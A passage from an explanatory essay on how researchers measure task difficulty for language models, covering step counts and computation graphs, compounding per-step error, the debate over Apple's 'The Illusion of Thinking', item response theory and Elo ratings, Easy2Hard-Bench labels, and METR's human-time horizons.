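The count depends on how finely the writer cuts up the solution. In one GSM8K problem, John pays a driver to take him to work and back, 30 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks a year. The driver charges $2 a mile and gets a $150 bonus every month. How much does John pay in a year? A brisk solution has three steps:

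1. Driving costs 30 × 2 × 5 × 50 × 2 = $30,000.
2. Bonuses cost 150 × 12 = $1,800.
3. The total is $31,800.

The first step contains four multiplications, so a solution with one operation per step has six steps. Llama-2-70b's correct solution has five calculations, and Hase and colleagues describe the problem as having eight steps. Under their cutoffs, the problem is easy if counted as three steps, medium if counted as five, and hard if counted as six or eight.

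Counting facts has a similar problem, because the number needed depends on what the solver already knows. One can work out whether Aristotle used a laptop from two facts, the dates of his life and the date the laptop was invented. Someone who already knows that the ancient Greeks had no computers needs only that fact.

Step counts still carry some information, since Llama-2-70b's accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. Hase and colleagues describe a study in which Fu and colleagues sorted examples from the same two datasets by number of steps and found that GPT-3 models did better when prompted with many-step examples than with few-step ones. This is compatible with a high SGR, despite the apparent conflict, because easy examples can recover most of the gap and still be less effective than hard ones.

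### Computation graphs

One way to make step counts consistent is to fix a method of solution and a list of permitted operations. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) do this with a computation graph, a diagram in which every number is a node and arrows run to it from the numbers used to compute it. For long multiplication, the permitted operations are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, carrying and joining digits together. With these operations, 7 × 49 works out as follows:

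| Operation | Result | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the digits | 7, 4, 9 | 0 |
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 1 |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 1 |
| Last digit of 63 | 3 | 2 |
| Carry from 63 | 6 | 2 |
| 28 + 6 | 34 | 3 |
| Join 34 and 3 | 343 | 4 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The graph's *depth* is its highest layer, here 4, and equals the number of operations that must happen one after another. *Width* is meant to measure how many numbers the solver must keep track of at once. It is the largest number of nodes that share the same shortest distance from an input. Here the width is 3, because the nodes 3, 6 and 34 are all two operations from an input. Dziri and colleagues also use *average parallelism*, the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 9/4 = 2.25.

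A plain step count treats twenty independent sums the same as twenty sums that each use the previous answer. Depth and width distinguish them, because the independent sums make a wide, shallow graph and the dependent ones make a deep, narrow graph.

However, the graph describes one method, and the solver may use another. Many people would multiply 7 by 50 and subtract 7, which takes fewer operations. Language models take shortcuts too. Dziri and colleagues found at least one error in the written working for 82.3% of a model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size it had not seen in training. The models also often got the first and last digits of a product right when the rest was wrong, since those digits depend mostly on the first and last digits of the inputs.

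Dziri and colleagues also ran what amounts to an easy-to-hard experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million small multiplications and testing it on larger ones. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the sizes used in training and dropped sharply beyond them. Training on the full working didn't help with wider or deeper graphs. These results may not conflict with the seemingly opposite findings of Hase and colleagues, because SGR is a relative measure and Dziri and colleagues report absolute accuracy. The tasks also differ. A pretrained model may already have the ability to solve a longer word problem and need only a few examples to elicit it, whereas GPT-3 probably never had a reliable procedure for long multiplication.

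### If every step can go wrong

Why should more steps make a problem harder at all? The simplest answer is that each one is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. Then:

P(solving an n-step problem) = pⁿ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

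n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of solving a problem falls to about 50% at 69 steps. The table gives the formula's results for the longest problems in GSM8K's easy and hard groups.

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 11 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 9% | 3 steps |
| 95% | 86% | 57% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 693 steps |

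The formula implies that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a solver can manage. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that when errors are rare, this number is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so a tenth of the errors means ten times the steps. The formula also implies that the difference in difficulty between problems with few steps and problems with many shrinks as models improve. Eleven-step problems are much harder than three-step ones for a solver with 80% accuracy per step, but barely harder for one with 99.9%.

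This is a useful baseline, but real solvers depart from it in several ways.

Accuracy per step isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without written reasoning, had a less than 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance wouldn't have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

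The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer in the record was correct, so length alone does some damage. It fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, which means that errors are correlated: one makes the next more likely. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reason before answering did not. (For a task that any error ruins, only the damage from length matters, since the attempt has already failed by the time a first error can cause a second.)

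Solvers can also catch their mistakes. Dziri and colleagues analyse a version of the model in which a solver that has made an error has a chance c of recovering at each step. If the error rate is ε, long-run success can't exceed c / (c + ε). When c is zero, this limit is zero, as in the simple formula. With a 1% error rate and a 4% chance of recovery, success would level off at 80% instead of falling towards zero. They argue that c is usually tiny, because they assume the solver returns to the right value by luck. That seems too pessimistic for a solver that deliberately checks its work.

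Steps differ in difficulty, and this is the departure from a constant error rate per step that matters most for measuring difficulty. A solver that has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it instead always gets 99 of the steps right and always fails the other one, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it never completes the task.

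*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests OpenAI's o4-mini on two puzzles. Tower of Hanoi requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Checkers Jumping requires swapping two equal sets of pieces on a line by sliding and jumping them. Pushkin and Abbé put the winning strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every Hanoi move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

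Sampling several answers to each step and choosing the most common one fixes the Tower of Hanoi errors, because the wrong answers are in the minority. This method can't fix a step that the model usually gets wrong. The hard steps also differed between models, so one can't identify them from the puzzle alone. In a step count, each hard step counts the same as an easy one.

### A bigger instance can be an easier one

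An *instance* is one particular case of a general problem, such as Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, and its size is the number the researcher increases to make the case longer, here the number of disks. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. But the same short rule produces every move. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the others on top of it. Someone who knows this rule can solve the twenty-disk case without working out anything new, although the solution takes far longer to write down.

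In other problems, the number of constraints matters more than the size. A standard example is random 3-SAT, in which the solver must set variables to true or false to satisfy a set of clauses. Each clause names three variables and a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them has that value. With few clauses per variable, many assignments work and a search program soon finds one. With very many, the program quickly runs into contradictions. The hardest instances for such programs lie in between, near 4.3 clauses per variable, which is about where random instances change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. Two instances with the same number of variables can therefore differ enormously in difficulty, and adding clauses can make an instance easier.

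Language models show a similar pattern on River Crossing. In this puzzle, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat with k seats, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solvable versions of the puzzle, ten times each. With four seats, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across, which can take 200 correct moves. It did worst, and wrote the most reasoning, with four or five pairs and three seats. A three-seat boat can carry at most five pairs across, so these instances are close to the limit of what is solvable and have few valid solutions. Sorting the puzzles by number of pairs would therefore have put the hardest ones in the easy set.

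### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) measured difficulty by instance size. It tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. A program checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure.

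On each puzzle, the models' accuracy fell as instance size grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also began writing less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm for Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

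In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) disputed what the experiments measured. The study had marked models wrong for failing to solve some River Crossing instances that were impossible because they had six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. In Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped early and explained that the full list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

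The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They point out that their models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from the same period, had little trouble with any of the two-seat puzzles, including the three-pair version that those models failed.

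The argument about output limits is weaker. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and he concedes that most models collapsed before nine. He suggests that the models' estimates of the available room were wrong. But with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

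Language models can get past eight disks, however, when the work is divided among many calls. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits Tower of Hanoi into single moves, gives each to a separate model call and takes a vote on the answer. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The original finding therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that reasoning models in early 2025 made errors when they wrote out long sequences of simple moves, even when they knew the method. Those errors occurred in carrying out a plan, so they are only weak evidence about whether the models could find one.

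Both sides also came to agree that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues report that models with accuracies above 50% on Hanoi instances of about 100 moves failed River Crossing instances of about ten. Lawsen argues that this is because each Hanoi move follows from a trivial rule, while other puzzles offer many possible moves at every turn. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions in training. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has separated their effects. Shojaee and colleagues recommend using size only to compare instances of the same puzzle. Even then, size can be slightly misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

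### Setting difficulty by construction

The main advantage of these measures is that a researcher can choose the difficulty in advance. A short program can generate a million multiplications of any length, along with their answers, so no one has to label them. This solves several problems with using exam questions in easy-to-hard studies. If the program is right, the answer key has no errors. Hard items are as plentiful as easy ones, so a shortage of them doesn't limit training set size. The researcher can widen the gap between training and test difficulty one digit at a time to see where performance drops, and can continue past the point where anyone could do the work by hand. New instances are also unlikely to have appeared word for word in a model's training data.

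A generator can produce instances with no solution, as the impossible river crossings show, so experimenters need a separate program to solve each instance before a model is tested on it. That program can also compute the length of the shortest solution and the number of legal moves available along the way, which together describe an instance better than its size does. Larger instances usually have longer prompts and answers, so experimenters also need to check that length alone isn't causing the failures.

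A more serious limitation is that the problems people most need help supervising don't come from generators. Nobody can adjust a parameter to make a medical diagnosis or a legal argument 10% harder, and neither has an agreed list of operations to count. Constructed problems are good for testing whether a model extends a procedure it has learned, but even their hardest instances are unusually easy to label, and a laptop can mark them in a second.

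## Estimating difficulty from who solves what: item response theory and Elo ratings

A medical or legal question may have no steps to count, but researchers can still measure its difficulty from which people or models answer it correctly. The simplest such measure is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but it depends on who made the attempts. An AMC 8 problem and an AIME problem might both have a solve rate of 50%, but the AIME problem is much harder because only strong older students qualify to attempt it.

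Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the solvers together.

### The Rasch model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the simplest IRT model in 1960. It gives each solver an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the Alcumus formula, where θ, the student's score, measures ability and b, the problem's score, measures difficulty. The student has a 50% chance of success when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

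Suppose four people answer the same ten questions, and each question is answered correctly by two of them. Ana and Ben then try item X, while Chloe and Dan try item Y.

| Solver | Shared questions right | Ability θ | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 of 10 | −1.39 | wrong | not tried |
| Ben | 3 of 10 | −0.85 | right | not tried |
| Chloe | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | not tried | wrong |
| Dan | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | not tried | right |

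X and Y both have a solve rate of 50%. We can compare them by setting the difficulty of the shared questions to zero. Ana's success rate of 20% then gives her an ability of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, and the same formula gives the other abilities. The difficulty of X is the value of b at which the predicted number of right answers equals the actual number, which is one. At b = −1.12, Ana has a 43% chance of solving X and Ben has a 57% chance, which add up to one. The same calculation for Y gives b = 1.12. Somebody who gets half the shared questions right would have a 75% chance of solving X and a 25% chance of solving Y.

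With only two attempts per item, each of these difficulties has a standard error of about 1.4 units, so a real study would need far more attempts. Without the shared questions, we also couldn't compare the two pairs of solvers, and Ana and Ben might be the stronger pair.

The calculation above estimated each person's ability from the shared questions alone, but Ben's success on X is also evidence of his ability. Joint fitting uses all the answers. One way is to estimate the abilities, use them to estimate the difficulties, use those to revise the abilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. In the example, Ben's ability rises to −0.67, Ana's falls to −1.64, and X's difficulty ends up at −1.16. Bayesian versions, such as the one Kordi and colleagues used, also start from a prior, which is an assumption about which abilities and difficulties are plausible. This keeps the estimates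 finite for items that everyone or no one solves.

If every solver attempts every item, however, the Rasch model ranks the items exactly as the solve rate does. The solvers' abilities are then the same for every item, so an item with fewer right answers gets a higher b, and two items with equally many right answers get the same b, no matter which solvers gave them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, reject the average failure rate, arguing that difficulty should also depend on the ability of the models that solve or fail an item. Kordi and colleagues make a similar argument. But both teams chose the Rasch model, and for most of their data every model answered every item in a dataset. Fitting the model to such data changes the spacing between items but not their order. Since Kordi and colleagues used only the order, to divide each dataset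 into ten equal groups, sorting the items by average accuracy should have produced essentially the same groups.

### A scale without a natural zero or unit

The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. The zero is therefore arbitrary, and software usually puts it at the average ability or the average difficulty. The unit is also a convention, which the Rasch model fixes by giving all items an equally steep curve. In models that let the steepness vary, doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the steepness of every curve gives the same predictions. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRIDGE* that IRT difficulties therefore have no intrinsic meaning, and they anchor theirs to the time people need for a task.

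A difficulty of 1.5 in one dataset may not be comparable to 1.5 in another unless the same solvers attempted both datasets and the difficulties were estimated in a single fit. Kordi and colleagues fitted each dataset separately. Their easiest tenth of ARC contains school science questions, while their easiest tenth of MATH contains only level 5 problems, because the leaderboard they took their data from tests models only on that level.

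### Discrimination, guessing and an upper limit

Researchers can give each item up to three more parameters:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

| Model | Estimated for each item | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL (Rasch) | b | a = 1, c = 0, d = 1 |
| 2PL | a, b | c = 0, d = 1 |
| 3PL | a, b, c | d = 1 |
| 4PL | a, b, c, d | nothing |

The parameter a is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates weaker solvers from stronger ones. If a is 2, the chance of success rises from 12% for a solver one unit below the item's difficulty to 88% for a solver one unit above it. If a is 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a flat curve implies some high-ability models failed the item, possibly because the answer key is wrong. The 2PL model can therefore distinguish two items with the same solve rate when strong solvers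 got one right and a mixture of solvers got the other right. The Rasch model can't do this if everyone tried both items.

When items differ in discrimination (a) as well as difficulty (b), the order of difficulty can depend on the solver. Take one item with a = 2 and b = 0 and another with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The second has the higher difficulty, and it is harder for a solver with ability 2, who has a 68% chance on it and a 98% chance on the first. But a solver with ability −2 has a 22% chance on the second item and only a 2% chance on the first. Rasch curves never cross, so a harder item is harder for every solver, which is what an easy/hard split assumes.

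Difficulty estimates also become unstable when an item's discrimination is close to zero. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this because it calculates difficulty by dividing a fitted number by the discrimination. Suppose a solver with ability 0 has a 30% chance of solving an item. The item's difficulty is 0.85 if its discrimination is 1, 8.5 if it is 0.1, and 17 if it is 0.05. A small error in a low discrimination can therefore give an ordinary item an extreme difficulty estimate.

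The parameter c is the chance of success for a solver who knows nothing, such as 0.25 on a question with four options. With c at 0.25, a solver whose ability equals b succeeds 62.5% of the time rather than 50%. Leaving out guessing can distort a difficulty ranking. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks in the study by Kordi and colleagues, has questions with 2 to 19 options, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The testing software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so no question is left blank. A model with no relevant ability would get about half of the two-option questions right and about 5% of the 19-option questions. Under the Rasch model, this would appear as a gap in difficulty of nearly three units.

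Finally, d is an upper limit on the probability of success. It is below 1 if even the best solvers sometimes fail, for instance because the question is ambiguous.

### Elo ratings

Chess organisers have ranked players with a close relative of the Rasch model for decades. In the rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, a player's expected score in a game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

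After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. A website can rate problems the same way by treating each attempt as a game between the solver and the problem. If a solver rated 1500 tries a problem rated 1700, the expected score E is 0.24. With K = 32, a success moves the solver up to 1524 and the problem down to 1676. A failure, which is more likely, moves them only to 1492 and 1708.

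The Elo formula is the Rasch model in different units. Since 10^(x/400) equals e^(x × ln 10 / 400), one Rasch unit corresponds to 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A gap of 400 points, or 2.3 Rasch units, means odds of ten to one. The conversion doesn't make ratings from different websites comparable, because each website's zero depends on its own players.

The two methods differ mainly in how they use the data. An IRT program fits the whole table of results at once and usually assumes that abilities stay constant. Elo updates ratings after each game and doesn't revisit earlier ones, so it takes little computation and can track players who improve. However, the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games, and K is the same for a problem with three attempts as for one with three thousand.

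Glicko-2, by the statistician Mark Glickman, fixes the second weakness. It gives every player and problem a *rating deviation* φ, which measures how uncertain the rating is, and a *volatility*, which measures how erratically the rating changes over time. For a single game, the update is:

new rating = old rating + φ′² × g × (result − expected result)

Here φ′ is the deviation after the game, and g is a factor that shrinks the update if the opponent's own rating is uncertain. Ratings and deviations are in Rasch units. Suppose a problem loses to an equally rated solver whose deviation is 52 Elo points. If the problem is new and has a deviation of 174 points, its rating falls by about 69 points. If it is well established and has a deviation of 52, its rating falls by about 8. (These figures ignore the small adjustment for volatility.)

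### How Easy2Hard-Bench got its labels

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of method to give every item in six datasets a numerical difficulty. The results for three of the datasets come from people, and those for the other three come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face tested thousands of openly available models.

| Dataset | Content | Items | Results used | Method |
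|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | School mathematics contests | 3,975 | Share of contestants who solved each problem | IRT |
| E2H-Codeforces | Programming contests | 7,663 | Contestants' submissions and ratings | Glicko-2 |
| E2H-Lichess | Chess puzzles | 76,763 | Players' and puzzles' ratings | Glicko-2 |
| E2H-GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 | Models' answers | IRT |
| E2H-ARC | School science | 1,172 | Models' answers | IRT |
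| E2H-Winogrande | Common-sense sentence completion | 1,267 | Models' answers | IRT |

The IRT model was usually a Rasch model with an added guessing parameter. Ding and colleagues rescaled the difficulties in each dataset to run from 0 to 1. This makes the datasets look comparable, but a chess puzzle and a programming problem that both score 0.4 may not be equally hard, because they have no solvers in common.

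The contest data are percentages and don't record who solved which problem, so Ding and colleagues had to assume that the contestants at each level are equally able from year to year. They used the AoPS ratings as a reference to put the contests on one scale, so even the labels that come from real results depend partly on an editor's judgement. They also removed the answer options from the AMC problems before giving them to models, but the labels describe how hard the problems were for students who could see five options. Some problems must be harder without them.

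For chess, Ding and colleagues used the puzzle ratings that the website Lichess had calculated with Glicko-2. For programming, they treated the submissions of rated contestants as games against the problems. Ratings correct for the ability of the people who submitted a solution, but not for how they chose which problems to attempt. A contestant who reads a problem and decides it is too hard to try leaves no failed submission, so the hardest problems may look easier than they are.

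Ding and colleagues wanted their model-based labels to match human judgements, so they used a greedy search to look for a subset of leaderboard models whose average accuracy ranked the items as much like the human ranking as possible. A greedy search builds a selection step by step, making the best available change each time. To check the results, 50 students chose the harder question in each pair they were shown. Each dataset had 100 pairs, and five students judged each pair. The IRT difficulties agreed with the majority of students on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the WinoGrande pairs, where chance would give 50%.

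These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the agreement is built in, because the search selected models for their agreement with human judgements, apparently the same ones. Ding and colleagues also left out pairs whose difficulties were too close to tell apart. And the students gave opinions about difficulty, which can differ greatly from actual solve rates, as the professors in Groningen showed. Several students complained that the ARC and WinoGrande pairs were hard to compare. On pairs from those two datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings agreed with the IRT difficulties only about 60% of the time, so one model's ratings of difficulty also differ from difficulty estimated from many models' errors.

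### Why more parameters made the estimates worse

Kordi and colleagues also used leaderboard results, with 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset, but they didn't select models to match people. They tried all the IRT models in the table above, plus the Rasch model with guessing, and found that the extra parameters often produced strange results.

The 4PL model put questions that no model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale. This can happen because an item whose upper limit d is zero has a zero predicted chance of success at any difficulty. The fit can therefore account for the failures with d alone, in which case the results contain no information about the difficulty b, and b stays close to its prior. Guessing parameters caused a similar confusion. A question that 90% of models solve could be easy, or it could be hard but very easy to guess, so some easy questions ended up with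 a high difficulty.

Kordi and colleagues used the plain Rasch model, in which difficulty is the only property of a question that affects its solve rate. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank questions, but the resulting estimates mix difficulty with the effect of guessing. For multiple-choice questions, setting the guessing parameter c to one divided by the number of options, instead of estimating it, would remove most of the ambiguity.

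The team then ran three checks:

- They refitted the model on random subsets containing 25%, 50% and 75% of the language models. The rank correlation with the full ranking was between 0.998 and 1.000 in every dataset.
- They tested two newer models from the Qwen3 family, which had played no part in the fit. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest.
- They looked for errors in the answer keys of the hardest questions. In GSM8K they found five, less than 4% of the hardest group, which is too few to explain why the group is hard.

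### What thousands of models can and cannot establish

The subset check shows that the ranking is precise. A random quarter of the leaderboard still contains more than a thousand models, enough to determine a solve rate to within about one and a half percentage points. But that quarter has the same mixture of models as the whole leaderboard, so the check gives little evidence about whether a different mixture would produce the same ranking.

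Many models on a leaderboard are modified versions of the same few base models, so they resemble each other. *PhyloLM* (2024) could largely sort 111 open and 45 proprietary models into their original families by comparing only their outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models from Hugging Face and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often when the two models shared a developer or base architecture, were similar in size, or were both more accurate. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. An IRT fit would rank such questions among the hardest, whether the cause is real difficulty,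 a misconception common to the models' training data or a mistake in the answer key.

IRT models assume that results are independent of one another once ability is accounted for. If they aren't, the effective number of solvers can be tiny. In survey statistics, N answers with an average correlation r carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. If the leftover correlation between models on an item were 0.1, either 1,000 or 4,000 models would give about as much information as ten independent ones. Nobody has measured r for these datasets, but the formula shows how a ranking can barely change between subsets and still be a poor guide to a different population of solvers.

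A stricter check would leave out whole model families, for example by fitting the difficulties without any model derived from Meta's Llama and then testing them on Llama models. The Qwen3 check comes closest and is evidence that the difficulties apply beyond the models in the fit, though earlier Qwen models were on the leaderboard.

Another option is to choose the solvers deliberately. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues (not the team that trained models on the easier levels of MATH) used only 12 models for most of its benchmarks. The team divided a public ranking into intervals and took one model from each, plus a few extra from the top and bottom. Each model tried every item up to 32 times. Leaving out any one model didn't change the estimated difficulties much. This design prevents a large group of nearly identical models from dominating the estimates, but it doesn't balance the sample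 by which earlier models the solvers were built from.

Estimated difficulties can change a lot with the kind of solver. In *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022) fitted separate Rasch models to the answers of 27 people and of 183 small language models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The items asked whether one sentence follows from another. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.88 for items about word meanings, such as whether a dog is an animal, but at 0.08 for items about negation. People got more than 90% of the negation items right, which left little variation to correlate with, while the models got 55%. Each category had only 15 items, so the individual figures are rough. The team also tested 57 models with an older design, and their difficulties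 matched the human ones slightly better than the transformers' did on world knowledge but not at all on word meanings.

The ARC and GSM8K results are based on older models, from the first version of the leaderboard, which ran from 2023 to 2024. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulties could shift as models improve.

### One ability or several

Every model described so far gives each solver a single ability. That works if solvers who are better at one kind of item are also better at the others. If one solver is good at algebra and poor at biology, and another is the reverse, a single ability can't predict the results of either, and whether an algebra item is harder than a biology item depends on the solver.

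*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* reports that MMLU questions on high-school politics and psychology discriminated best between models of different overall ability, while college mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics discriminated worst. This may be because mathematical skill is partly separate from whatever else makes models good at MMLU, or because most of the models were guessing on the mathematics questions, which would also flatten the item response curves.

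Multidimensional IRT gives each solver several abilities. With two of them, the formula becomes:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

An item that needs only algebra would have a large a₁ and an a₂ of zero. Such a model can describe the results better, but it no longer puts the items in a single order, which an easy-to-hard study needs to split its data.

The practical alternative is to fit a Rasch model to each subject separately, but this makes the datasets much smaller. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject, and dividing each subject into ten groups by difficulty leaves about 86 questions per group. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on groups of fewer than 55 questions from two smaller datasets, the models showed no meaningful sign of having learned the task.

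## Human completion time

Completion times are easier to interpret than IRT difficulties. If a task takes a skilled person four hours, we know roughly how much work it is and what it would cost to hire someone to do it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has done the most to establish human completion time as a measure of difficulty. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), its researchers timed people on most of 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ran AI models on the same tasks.

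| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for a graphics card | 8 hours |

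### How METR labels a task

For tasks longer than about a minute, METR times contractors who work in the relevant field. The contractors have about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the AI models and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. METR employees did the shortest tasks, using an app that started the timer only after they had read the general instructions.

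The contractors know the field but are new to the project. A software package's maintainer remembers its past bugs and knows where to look in the code and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Kwa and colleagues call such information context, and they designed the tasks to need little of it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

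METR labels each task with the geometric mean of the successful completion times, discarding failed attempts. Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 40 and 180 minutes and a fourth gives up. The label is the cube root of 30 × 40 × 180, which is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 83. Completion times are usually short with a few much longer ones, so one slow person can dominate an ordinary average. The geometric mean also predicted the models' success better.

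Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for counting only successes. First, to use the failures properly, they would need to know how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent, and measuring that would take far more attempts. Second, many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others seem to have got bored or been interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early, because they could earn more by moving on.

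Seven machine learning research tasks each have a label of eight hours because contractors had eight hours to achieve the best score they could. An AI model passes if it matches the average score of the people who spent seven to nine hours.

METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task, but that 29% of the tasks (about 66, compared with 21 in the original suite) have an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded. These estimates are closer to the expert ratings discussed earlier than to measurements, and they probably cover many of the tasks that people find hardest.

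### From task times to a time horizon

METR uses the labels to calculate each model's 50% *time horizon*, the human completion time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. (The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person.) The calculation fits this curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's time label, h is the AI model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty, and β can differ between AI models.

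Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4:1 to 1:4, over four doublings of task length. Each doubling therefore halves the odds, which corresponds to a β of 0.69.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4:1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2:1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1:1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1:2 | 33% |
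| 4 hours | 1:4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1:8 | 11% |

The model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human one hour, so its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. They fit the curve to all of a model's results at once and give less weight to each task from a large group of similar tasks.

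Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a given model. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every one-hour task.

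### Biases in the labels

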